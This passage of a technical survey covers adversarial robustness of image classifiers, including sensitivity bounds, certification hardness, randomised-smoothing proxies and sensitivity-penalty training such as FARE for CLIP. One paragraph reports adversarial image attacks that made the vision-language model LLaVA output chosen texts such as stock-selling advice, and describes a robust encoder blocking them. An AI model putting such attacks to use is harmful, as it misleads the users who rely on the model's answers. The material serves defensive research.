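| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 0.90 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 0.45 | 64% | 48% |

The score ranks the three loss gaps correctly, but when the score fell by a fifth, the gap fell by more than three quarters. The score does not rank robust accuracy correctly, because the network also loses much of its clean accuracy with the smallest images.

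The score is also the same for every task that uses the same features and images. On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, Nern and colleagues fitted final layers that predicted a shape's size, orientation or position. The score was 2.29 after adversarial pretraining, 23.8 after standard pretraining and 29.25 for an untrained network. The scaled loss gaps were at most 0.10 for the adversarially pretrained network and at least 1.20 for the other two, so the score clearly separated the robust network from the others. The untrained network had a higher score than the one with standard pretraining, but a smaller gap on two of the four tasks.

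### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Linear probing does not change the features, so a score computed before transfer remains valid afterwards. Nern and colleagues propose comparing scores on the pretraining data and the new data. The ImageNet network scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10, which suggested that its robustness would not transfer.

Fine-tuning updates every weight, including those that produce the features. The next table covers the CIFAR-100 network after linear probing (LP), full fine-tuning (FT), and probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT).

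| Task | Method | AS score afterwards | L(W) × AS score | Loss gap | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LP | 0.98 | 4.3 | 0.74 | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 6.44 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | FT | 8.93 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 3.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LP | 2.11 | 9.7 | 0.80 | 56.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LP-FT | 4.27 | 19.6 | 5.98 | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FT | 6.68 | 8.4 | 4.49 | 40% |
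| Intel Image | LP | 1.05 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 56.8% |
| Intel Image | LP-FT | 3.02 | 9.3 | 3.06 | 27.1% |
| Intel Image | FT | 6.86 | 7.5 | 5.62 | 7.5% |

In seven of the nine pairs of methods within the three tasks, the method with the higher score also has the larger loss gap. The two exceptions are LP-FT against FT on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, where LP-FT has the lower score but the larger gap. LP-FT's final layer has much larger weights, which the score does not include. Multiplying the score by L(W) corrects the order of both pairs but makes the order wrong for two others, FT against LP on Fashion-MNIST and FT against LP-FT on Intel Image. The product, which is the quantity in the theorem, therefore predicts the order no better than the score alone.

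With the ImageNet network on Intel Image, sensitivity scores and loss gaps followed the same order, but robust accuracy did not. Fine-tuning raised the score from 2.7 to 3.8, yet robust accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 85.8%, because clean accuracy increased.

Nern and colleagues found no relationship between the score before transfer and robust accuracy after fine-tuning. They noticed, however, that fine-tuning preserved more robustness than linear probing when that score was high. On Fashion-MNIST, where the ImageNet network started with a score of 53.2, robust accuracy was 63.5% after fine-tuning and 0% after probing. They regard this as a first indication that a high score could identify when fine-tuning is the better choice. But both very high scores come from the ImageNet network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the network.

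### Sensitivity during training against new attacks

In a 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues compared sensitivity with the loss gap during training. They started from a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks and fine-tuned it for 25 epochs on both ℓ2 attacks and the spatial attack stAdv. They repeated the fine-tuning without a penalty, with a penalty on sensitivity, and with a penalty on the logit change under random noise. In each run they recorded the sum of the two sensitivities and the gap between the union loss and the clean loss.

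They report a visible correlation in all three runs but give no coefficient. The curves within one run are weak evidence, because both quantities rose during fine-tuning and any two quantities that rise over the same 25 epochs will be correlated. The comparison between runs is stronger evidence, because the researchers intervened with penalties that lowered the sensitivity, and the loss gap was also lower throughout.

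The experiment also shows why a rising loss gap isn't always bad. The gap grew both with and without the penalties. With them, the clean loss and the union loss both fell, but the clean loss fell faster. Without a penalty, the clean loss fell while the union loss rose.

An expansion function turns a network's variation over a known threat set into a limit on its variation over a larger one. In 2022, Dai and colleagues measured what these functions look like for real networks. They trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without a penalty on variation, and saved each one repeatedly during training. This gave 315 saved models for each of two known threat sets, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. For each model they measured the variation over the known set and over a larger set, either a bigger ball of the same type or a union with the other type of ball.

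In all four combinations, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all 315 points. Some line through the origin lies above any finite set of points whose known variation is positive, so the useful findings are that the slope was small and that variation over the larger set grew less than proportionally to the known variation. These findings come from 315 snapshots of 15 training runs of one architecture, all adversarially trained and measured on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, so they don't show that the same line would cover another architecture or a spatial attack.

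For ResNet-18 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255, the same paper also measures how much larger the cross-entropy loss is under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks of increasing strength than under the training attack. A stronger penalty on variation made this difference smaller at every attack strength. Shrinking the logits could also reduce the difference, but these networks classified more images correctly under attacks they had not trained on, which shrinking the logits cannot achieve.

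Dai and colleagues warned that their bounds may predict poorly, and the measurements by Nern and colleagues support this. A very high sensitivity is a useful warning, but its exact value is a poor predictor of how much damage an attack will do.

### The logit margin alone

Computing a sensitivity takes many gradient steps for each input, whereas computing the logit margin takes one pass through the network. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the margin is enough to find inputs with fragile decisions. They call a network margin-consistent if sorting inputs by logit margin gives the same order as sorting them by distance from the decision boundary in input space. They prove that a threshold on the margin can perfectly separate robust from non-robust inputs at every radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

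A limit on sensitivity does not guarantee that inputs with larger logit margins are farther from the decision boundary. If the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of input change, an input at distance 0.3 from the boundary can have a margin of at most 0.6, and one at distance 0.6 can have a margin of at most 1.2. The closer input may still have the larger margin, for example 0.5 compared with 0.2. Under this limit, an input with a large margin must be far from the boundary, but one with a small margin may be far from it too.

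Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated the distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images with an attack that looks for the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation. They then compared the two orders with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of the networks. A value of 0.75 means that seven out of eight pairs of images are in the same order.

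In those 30 networks, a margin threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at radius 8/255 also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. The feature criterion is much stricter. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 network of Nern and colleagues, it excluded about 68% of the robust images but accepted no image that their attack could break. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

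The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged more than 80% of their robust images. The network with the 0.43 correlation was among the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks, with 63.89% robust accuracy, so robustness doesn't guarantee that the margin is informative. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the distance from the features, which raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. Training this network requires first running the attack on several thousand images.

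Judging robustness by the margin alone means assuming that every input has about the same sensitivity. The margin can rank inputs within one network, but a threshold chosen for that network does not apply to another whose logits have a different scale. Ngnawé and colleagues also leave open what happens when an attacker designs inputs to have misleadingly large margins.

### Calibrated proxy certificates

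*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to a signal of this kind. It starts from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The noise limits how fast the probability can change, so certification only requires measuring how far p is above one half. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires p to exceed 0.84.

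Estimating p reliably takes many passes through the network. The main experiments used 1,950 per image, plus 50 to find the winning class. The proxy replaces the 1,950 passes with one, and approves the prediction if the network's score on a single noisy copy is above a threshold.

The calibration works as follows.

1. Run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images from the same source as the future inputs.
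2. Among those that the full certificate rejects, count how many the proxy would approve at each threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the rate of such approvals stays within a limit that is stricter than the target.

The limit has to be stricter because an attacker may have moved the input before the proxy sees it. The limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) for a target of 5%, radius r and noise σ. With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. The procedure also counts one extra error as a safeguard, so n calibration images cannot support a rate below 1/(n + 1). Radius 0.75 would require about 1,200 images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. Their basic method has no result at that radius, but a variant that uses 20,000 passes per image for calibration does.

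On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and radius 0.14, the full certificate approved 70.06% of images and the proxy 56.11%. The proxy's measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. The proxy used 51 passes per image, including 50 for the label, compared with 2,000 for the full certificate. Using the full certificate only on the images that the proxy rejected raised the approved share to 72.35% and the average number of passes to 829. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29.01% and the full certificate 54.65%, so the proxy loses more coverage at larger radii.

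The 5% limit is an average over future inputs and calibration sets. The error rate can be higher for a particular class or calibration set, and it was 5.79% in one experiment with a different network. The guarantee does not hold if future inputs come from a different source than the calibration images. An individual approved image has no guarantee of its own, unlike an image whose upper bound on S(x) is below m(x)/√2.

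## Why output sensitivity can be minimised

A defender can reduce output sensitivity during training by estimating it on a sample, computing the gradient of the estimate with respect to the network's weights, and applying gradient descent. Nobody has an efficient method for computing it exactly in deep networks, so training usually uses the lower bounds that PGD finds.

### Gradients from a sample

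The theorems bound the loss gap by a Lipschitz constant times the average sensitivity on a sample, plus a sampling term. For a loss with a fixed upper limit, the sampling term does not depend on the weights, so training only has to lower the average. Each input contributes its own term to that average, so a random batch of 128 images gives an unbiased estimate of the average and its gradient, which is what stochastic gradient descent needs. Chu's certificate depends on the largest rate over all data points, so a batch cannot estimate it without bias, because any batch that leaves out the worst point gives too low a value.

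Each term is itself a maximum over the threat set, and the perturbation that attains it can change whenever the weights change. It might seem that the gradient has to account for this change. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 shows that it doesn't. Let f(θ, x′) be the distance between the perturbed and clean logits when the network has weights θ, and let x* be the only point of the threat set where this distance is largest. Then

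gradient of S(x) with respect to θ = gradient of f(θ, x*) with respect to θ, with x* held fixed

The theorem requires the threat set to be closed and bounded and the gradient in θ to be continuous. Because x* maximises the distance, small permitted changes to x* leave the distance unchanged to first order, so the gradient has no term for how x* moves with θ. In practice, PGD estimates x* and one ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient.

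In the worked example, the maximising perturbation δ = (0.5, 0) changes the logits by (1, 0, 0). The gradient of the output sensitivity with respect to W is the outer product of the unit vector along the logit change and δ, which is 0.5 for the weight of 2 and zero for every other weight. The opposite perturbation, (−0.5, 0), also attains the maximum and gives the same gradient. A gradient step of size 0.4 lowers the weight from 2 to 1.8 and the output sensitivity from 1.0 to 0.9.

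When several perturbations tie for the largest change in the logits, a gradient step that reduces the change for one of them can increase the sensitivity. Suppose a linear map has three inputs and two outputs, its rows are (0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the attacker can change each input by up to 1. The perturbations (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both move the outputs by the maximum Euclidean distance, 1.17. A step of size 0.1 along the negative gradient at (1, 1, 1) reduces the distance for that perturbation but increases it for the other, which raises the sensitivity to 1.22. A step of the same size along the negative average of the two gradients lowers it to 1.04.

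Mądry and colleagues state, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that moving against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that the loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. If there is one maximiser, the loss must then fall in the opposite direction, but if there are several, it can rise in both directions, as the sensitivity does in the example above. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes this objection to adversarial training of language-processing models, and describes an algorithm that looks for the steepest descent direction using several adversarial examples per input. Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but a finite step can cause the same problem when two perturbations are nearly tied.

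### Labels, scale and unknown attacks

A defender can compute output sensitivity without labels, and so can also minimise it on unlabelled inputs. Adversarial training on cross-entropy needs labels both to choose the perturbation and to update the weights.

Output sensitivity also has a minimum of zero, which a network reaches when its logits are constant over each threat set. Cross-entropy under attack has no minimum that a network can reach. Melis and colleagues prove that it approaches zero only as the margins on the perturbed inputs grow without limit. A network that classifies every perturbed input correctly can therefore lower this loss just by scaling up its logits. Multiplying the logits in the worked example by ten cuts the loss under attack from 0.705 to 0.022 without changing any decision. It also raises the output sensitivity from 1.0 to 10, so a sensitivity penalty counteracts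 the growth in the logits.

Training a network to match the probabilities of a second network, called a teacher, also gives a finite target. Melis and colleagues show that the best difference between two logits is then the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities for those two classes. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the target difference is 2.9.

A defender can also start reducing output sensitivity before knowing every attack. The upper bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks contains one sensitivity term for each attack, and the defender can immediately lower the term for the known attack. Dai and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 for adding the penalty in the first round of training. However, their theorem doesn't cover how the other term changes in the meantime, and it can rise.

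A linear score on a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 inputs. If it uses only one of them, with weight 1, its sensitivity is 0.5 for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and 0.03 for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. If it instead puts a weight of about 0.016 on every input, the ℓ2 sensitivity falls to 0.45, but the ℓ∞ sensitivity rises to 1.57 because the attacker can now use every input.

The expansion function in the 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues handles this case correctly but offers little reassurance. When the ℓ2 sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the limit on the ℓ∞ sensitivity falls from 1.74 to 1.57, but the actual ℓ∞ sensitivity rises about fiftyfold to reach that limit. Lowering the sensitivity for a known attack therefore improves the guarantee against an unknown one, but experiments are needed to determine whether it improves the network's behaviour.

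### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier h(x) = Wx, output sensitivity is the largest value of ‖Wδ‖₂ over the permitted perturbations δ. For each fixed δ, ‖Wδ‖₂ is convex in W. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so output sensitivity is too, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

Convexity also makes ties less harmful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to every minimiser, even if the sensitivity temporarily rises. In the three-input example, the step that raised the sensitivity from 1.17 to 1.22 also moved the weights closer to the minimum at zero, reducing the length of the weight vector from 1.09 to 0.99.

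The gradient of a distance does not shrink as the distance approaches zero. In the worked example, its length stays 0.5 however small the largest weight becomes, so fixed-size steps eventually jump back and forth across zero. Smaller steps avoid this, and so does penalising the squared distance, whose gradient shrinks with the distance.

Whether the maximum can be computed exactly depends on the shape of the threat set and the measure of logit change. The table includes both ℓ∞ and Euclidean distance.

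| Threat set | Logit distance | Largest change | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ball, radius 0.5 | Euclidean | radius × largest singular value of W | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 ball, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ | radius × length of the longest row | 1.0 |
| ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.3 | ℓ∞ | radius × largest row sum of absolute values | 0.6 |
| ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.3 | Euclidean | no efficient formula (NP-hard) | 0.67 |

The last row is the usual case for image classifiers. Because the distance is convex in δ, its maximum lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where the attacker changes every input coordinate by the full radius. The ball has four corners in the worked example, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR image. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find this maximum, or even approximate it with a relative error below about 0.75%, unless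 P = NP.

The proof encodes maximum cut, a problem known to be hard, which asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The linear map has one input per node and one output per edge, equal to the difference between the edge's two nodes. If every input is 1 or −1, an edge between the groups contributes 2 or −2 and every other edge contributes 0. The largest Euclidean distance is therefore twice the square root of the largest number of edges that can run between the groups. In a triangle that number is two, so the distance is 2√2, or about 2.83.

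This construction needs as many outputs as the graph has edges, whereas a classifier may have only ten logits. For a fixed number of outputs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by listing the corners of the set of reachable outputs, but this is of little help because with 3,072 inputs and ten logits there can be about 10²⁶ corners. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of outputs. Their inputs are 0 or 1 rather than −1 or 1, but adding one input converts their problem into the ℓ∞ problem. For any fixed accuracy, some algorithms avoid this growing exponent, but their running time rises steeply as the required error shrinks.

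### A closed form for the last layer

The last layer of a deep network is linear, so one can directly calculate the effect of perturbing its input features. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, let an adversary move these features by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. With two classes and the logistic loss, the worst case reduces the margin by ε times the length of the weight vector, as in a linear classifier with a single score. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the length. The gradient of the worst-case loss is then exact, and training needs no inner search.

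With three or more classes and cross-entropy, the result is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound adds ε · ‖W_j − W_y‖₂ to the logit of each wrong class j, where W_j and W_y are the rows of W for class j and the correct class. In the worked example, where the features are the inputs and ε is 0.5, this adds 1.12 to the logit of class 2 and 1.0 to that of class 3. The resulting loss is 0.718, slightly above the true worst case of 0.705, because no single perturbation achieves both increases.

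Shen and colleagues use the formula to protect classifiers against shifts in the data within groups, such as a change in the kinds of photographs in a rare group, so they choose ε without considering attacks on the input. The formula limits the loss under attack only if ε is at least the distance an attacker can move the features, and the hard part is finding that distance for the layers below.

### What exact values would cost

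Output sensitivity can be hard to compute over an ℓ2 ball even for a network with one hidden layer. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana study networks that add up ReLU units, f(x) = Σ max(0, a_r · x), where a_r is the input weight vector of unit r. The output is 0 at x = 0. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around that point, the largest change in the output is ε times the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up some of the a_r. Deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. In effect, the attacker has to choose which units to switch on, and each additional unit doubles the number of possible choices.

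For ReLU networks in general, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the largest output over all inputs within any constant factor is NP-hard. The obvious exact method lists the regions of input space on which the network is linear and finds the largest output in each. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions can grow as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. Froese and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse.

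Training with PGD therefore minimises a lower bound on output sensitivity. Danskin's theorem no longer strictly applies. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes this about adversarial training and adds that the method works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly justify the method by observing that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set around it, so a descent step using the gradient there still reduces the worst case over that set.

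If the search does much worse than that, the gradient can be useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that inner solutions far from the optimum can give misleading gradients. This happens in the worked example when the search gets stuck at (0, 0.5), where the gradient involves only the weight of 1. A step of size 0.4 lowers that weight to 0.8 and the measured sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.4, but the true sensitivity stays at 1.0.

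Minimising an upper bound avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues did this in 2018 with their box volume. They compared their fast method with an exact solver on nearly 200 networks. The fast method usually overestimated the volume slightly, but occasionally by a large amount.

Minimising an upper bound can make a network's robustness provable but reduce its clean accuracy, as Melis and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They first trained a network adversarially, which gave a clean accuracy of 73.55% and a robust accuracy of 41.99% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten images. They then trained a second network of the same design with an upper bound on its loss from IBP, using the first as a teacher. The verifier certified 35.84% of images for this network, but its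 clean accuracy was 53.69%, about 20 points lower than the first network's.

### The constant network

Sensitivity alone is a poor training objective because a network that ignores its input has zero sensitivity. If such a network gives all k classes the same logit, its cross-entropy is ln k on every input, with or without an attack. That is 2.30 for ten classes and 1.10 for the three classes in the worked example, compared with a loss of 0.705 under attack for the example's own network. The objective therefore needs a classification loss, with sensitivity added as a penalty of weight λ.

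The penalty weight λ determines whether the constant network is optimal. Suppose training can only multiply all the weights in the worked example by a common factor c. With no penalty, the loss under attack keeps falling as c grows, so no value of c is best. With λ = 0.1, the loss under attack plus the penalty is smallest at c ≈ 3.4. Once λ exceeds about 0.48, the sum is smallest at c = 0, which gives the constant network.

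### Fine-tuning image encoders without labels

A classification loss rules out the constant network but needs labels, so a label-free method must rule it out another way. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP isn't trained on the task. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images, also use CLIP's image encoder.

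Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy φ_org of the original image encoder and fine-tunes a second copy φ to minimise

the maximum, over all z in the ℓ∞ ball around x, of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖₂²

This loss is close to a squared feature sensitivity, but it measures distance from the original encoder's clean embedding. A constant encoder has a high loss because the original embeddings differ between images. The loss also limits the new encoder's feature sensitivity. The clean image is in the threat set, so if the loss is L, both φ(z) and φ(x) lie within √L of the original embedding, and the distance between them is at most 2√L. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in an image's embedding can change its cosine similarity to a text only slightly, so the new encoder still works for zero-shot classification.

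They trained for two passes through ImageNet without its labels, using ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains adversarially with cross-entropy on the ImageNet labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 other datasets, for encoders trained at two radii.

| Encoder (training radius) | Clean, other datasets | Robust at 2/255, other datasets | Robust at 4/255, other datasets | Clean, ImageNet | Robust at 4/255, ImageNet |
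|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 37.3% |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% |

Labels helped on the dataset they came from. On other datasets, FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at the same training radius. Its robustness was similar in most cases, but at the smaller radius it was clearly less robust to the stronger attack. It is fairer to compare models with similar clean accuracy, and FARE trained at 4/255 (61.1%) was more robust to both attacks than TeCoA trained at 2/255 (60.0%).

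Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's lower accuracy on other datasets to its use of a fixed set of ImageNet class names, which lets training distort the embeddings of everything else. TeCoA's training loss also does not depend on the length of an embedding, which vision-language models use. FARE's anchor reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell from 62.6% for the original CLIP to 18.3% for FARE at 4/255.

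The robust encoder also protected LLaVA, with no retraining of the language model. The researchers ran 10,000-step attacks at radius 4/255 to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 25 images for each text. All 150 attacks succeeded with the original encoder and none with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. The TeCoA encoder trained at that radius also blocked every attack, but LLaVA's captions and answers on clean images were worse than with FARE.

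Later papers apply the same idea to other encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends robust training to CLIP's text encoder. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) adapts label-free training to networks that turn an image into a sequence of codes. Supervised adversarial training of the tokenizer and a classifier together gave the best clean and robust accuracy on Imagenette, the dataset used for training. Clean performance dropped severely when that tokenizer was put back into a larger model and tested on two other tasks. The label-free version also improved robustness on other datasets. The two methods used different training radii (4/255 with labels and 8/255 without), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

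The choice of images matters even when no labels are needed. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies FARE to the encoders of world models, which predict how an environment will change. In its experiments, images from the task itself worked better than a generic set such as ImageNet, in contrast to the findings for CLIP. It suggests that the encoder has to keep the information that matters for the task while discarding what an attacker adds, and that generic images do not show which information to keep.

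Staying close to the original embeddings may also be the wrong target for some tasks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies systems that work out where a photograph was taken by ranking stored images by similarity. It points out that FARE and related methods do not train the ranking. These methods include LORE, which makes closeness to the original encoder an explicit constraint. The paper's method keeps FARE's anchor to the original embeddings, gradually increases the attack radius during training, and adds a loss on the ranking of the correct match that is hardest to find.

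## Training with a sensitivity penalty

A defender who has labels can keep an ordinary classification loss and add output sensitivity to it as a penalty. In 2025, Dai and colleagues trained image classifiers to minimise

loss under attack + λ · average output sensitivity

with the same threat set in both terms. The weight λ fixes the exchange rate between the terms, so that a fall of 1 in sensitivity makes up for a rise of λ in the loss.

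### One training step

The two terms need separate searches, because the perturbation that raises the loss most is usually not the one that moves the logits farthest. In the worked example, the first is about (−0.475, 0.157) and the second is (0.5, 0) or its opposite. One step on a batch looks like this:

```
for a batch of images x with labels y:
    # search 1: raise the classification loss
    x_adv = a random point of C(x)
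    repeat 10 times:
        g     = gradient of loss(h(x_adv), y) with respect to x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv + a · direction(g), moved back into C(x)

    # search 2: move the logits away from h(x)
    x_far = a random point of C(x)
    g     = gradient of ‖h(x_far) − h(x)‖₂ with respect to x_far
    x_far = x_far + b · direction(g), moved back into C(x)

    total   = mean of loss(h(x_adv), y) + λ · mean of ‖h(x_far) − h(x)‖₂
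    weights = weights − learning rate · gradient of total
```

The last gradient passes through both h(x_far) and h(x), so the step changes the clean logits as well as the perturbed ones.

Adversarial training with ten search steps takes 11 forward-backward passes per batch, including the one that updates the weights. The penalty adds one pass for its own search and two for the update, at x and at x_far. That makes about 14 passes, or 27% more computation.

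Generating all the training perturbations with a single search step is risky because it can cause what You and Lee describe as "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network becomes robust to one-step attacks and abruptly loses its robustness to PGD. Dai and colleagues use one step only for the penalty and ten for the classification loss, which probably lowers that risk.

In the worked example, the cross-entropy and the sensitivity penalty push the weight of 2 in opposite directions. At the loss-maximising perturbation, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to this weight is −0.27, so plain adversarial training increases the weight, and the sensitivity with it. The gradient of the sensitivity is 0.5. With λ = 1 the sum is 0.23, so the step lowers the weight. The two gradients cancel at λ ≈ 0.53.

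### Euclidean distance, KL divergence and a quadratic penalty

The objective resembles TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES minimises

ℓ(h(x), y) + β · the maximum, over all x′ in C(x), of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities, β is a weight, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_j · ln(p_j / q_j) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The classification loss in TRADES covers only the clean input, so all the robustness has to come from the divergence. Dai and colleagues apply the classification loss to a perturbed input and use the penalty as an addition.

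Scaling the logits also affects the two distances differently. In the worked example, multiplying every logit by ten raises the output sensitivity from 1.0 to 10 but lowers the largest KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.02, because the classifier is then almost certain of class 1 throughout the threat set. A KL penalty therefore does little to stop the logits of a confident network from growing. The KL divergence has the advantage of needing no centring, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change it.

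*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares TRADES with ordinary adversarial training (AT) on ResNet-18 networks, averaging over three runs. It measures robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same kind of perturbation as in training.

| Dataset | Attack | AT, clean | AT, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 82.92% | 46.74% | 79.67% | 47.62% |
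| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 56.56% | 25.02% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 46.32% | 17.07% | 46.75% | 16.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 87.76% | 66.36% | 83.99% | 65.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 65.00% | 39.27% | 61.25% | 40.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2 | 59.36% | 40.90% | 57.61% | 42.33% |

TRADES lost clean accuracy in five of the six settings, by up to 3.8 points, and gained robust accuracy in three, by at most 1.4 points. These figures don't cover attacks absent from training, where Dai and colleagues found that their Euclidean penalty helped most. They don't list TRADES among their baselines, so their results don't show which distance generalizes better to new attacks.

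Logit pairing squares the Euclidean distance, so one image whose logits move by 4 counts as much as four images whose logits each move by 2. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the most sensitive images and has almost no effect on those whose logits barely move.

You and Lee train on their quadratic upper bound, which is the clean loss, plus a linear term g · Δ, plus a quarter of the squared logit change. The bound fixes the weight of the squared term, so there is no λ to tune. Because the linear term depends on the direction of the logit change, two perturbations that move the logits equally far get different penalties if one moves them towards a wrong class. Computing g needs no extra backpropagation, so the linear term adds little computation.

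You and Lee propose their quadratic loss for fast adversarial training, which finds perturbations in a single step. The quadratic loss overestimates the true loss and tends to produce larger gradients, which they consider useful early in training and too pessimistic later. One of their two algorithms therefore weights the quadratic loss by 1 − t/T in epoch t of T and the ordinary adversarial loss by t/T. They report that the quadratic loss made existing fast methods more robust, which they attribute to a smoother loss surface.

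### Training against one attack

Dai and colleagues tested their penalty on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette. They initially trained each network for 100 epochs and kept the version from the epoch that did best against the attacks the defender knew. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks trained only against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5, with and without the penalty.

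| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Union of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| λ = 1 | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |

The penalty raised accuracy under the spatial attack by 46 points, although neither network was trained on spatial perturbations. ℓ2 accuracy stayed the same, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The bound on the loss gap does not predict such a large gain, and the gain depends on how networks of this kind happen to behave.

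A separate set of runs varied λ and tested each network against twelve attacks. Eight came from a benchmark of distortions that defenders rarely train on, including snow, pixelation, JPEG artefacts, elastic warping and kaleidoscope patterns.

| λ | Clean | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 90.40% | 69.70% | 2.27% | 38.16% | 0.74% |
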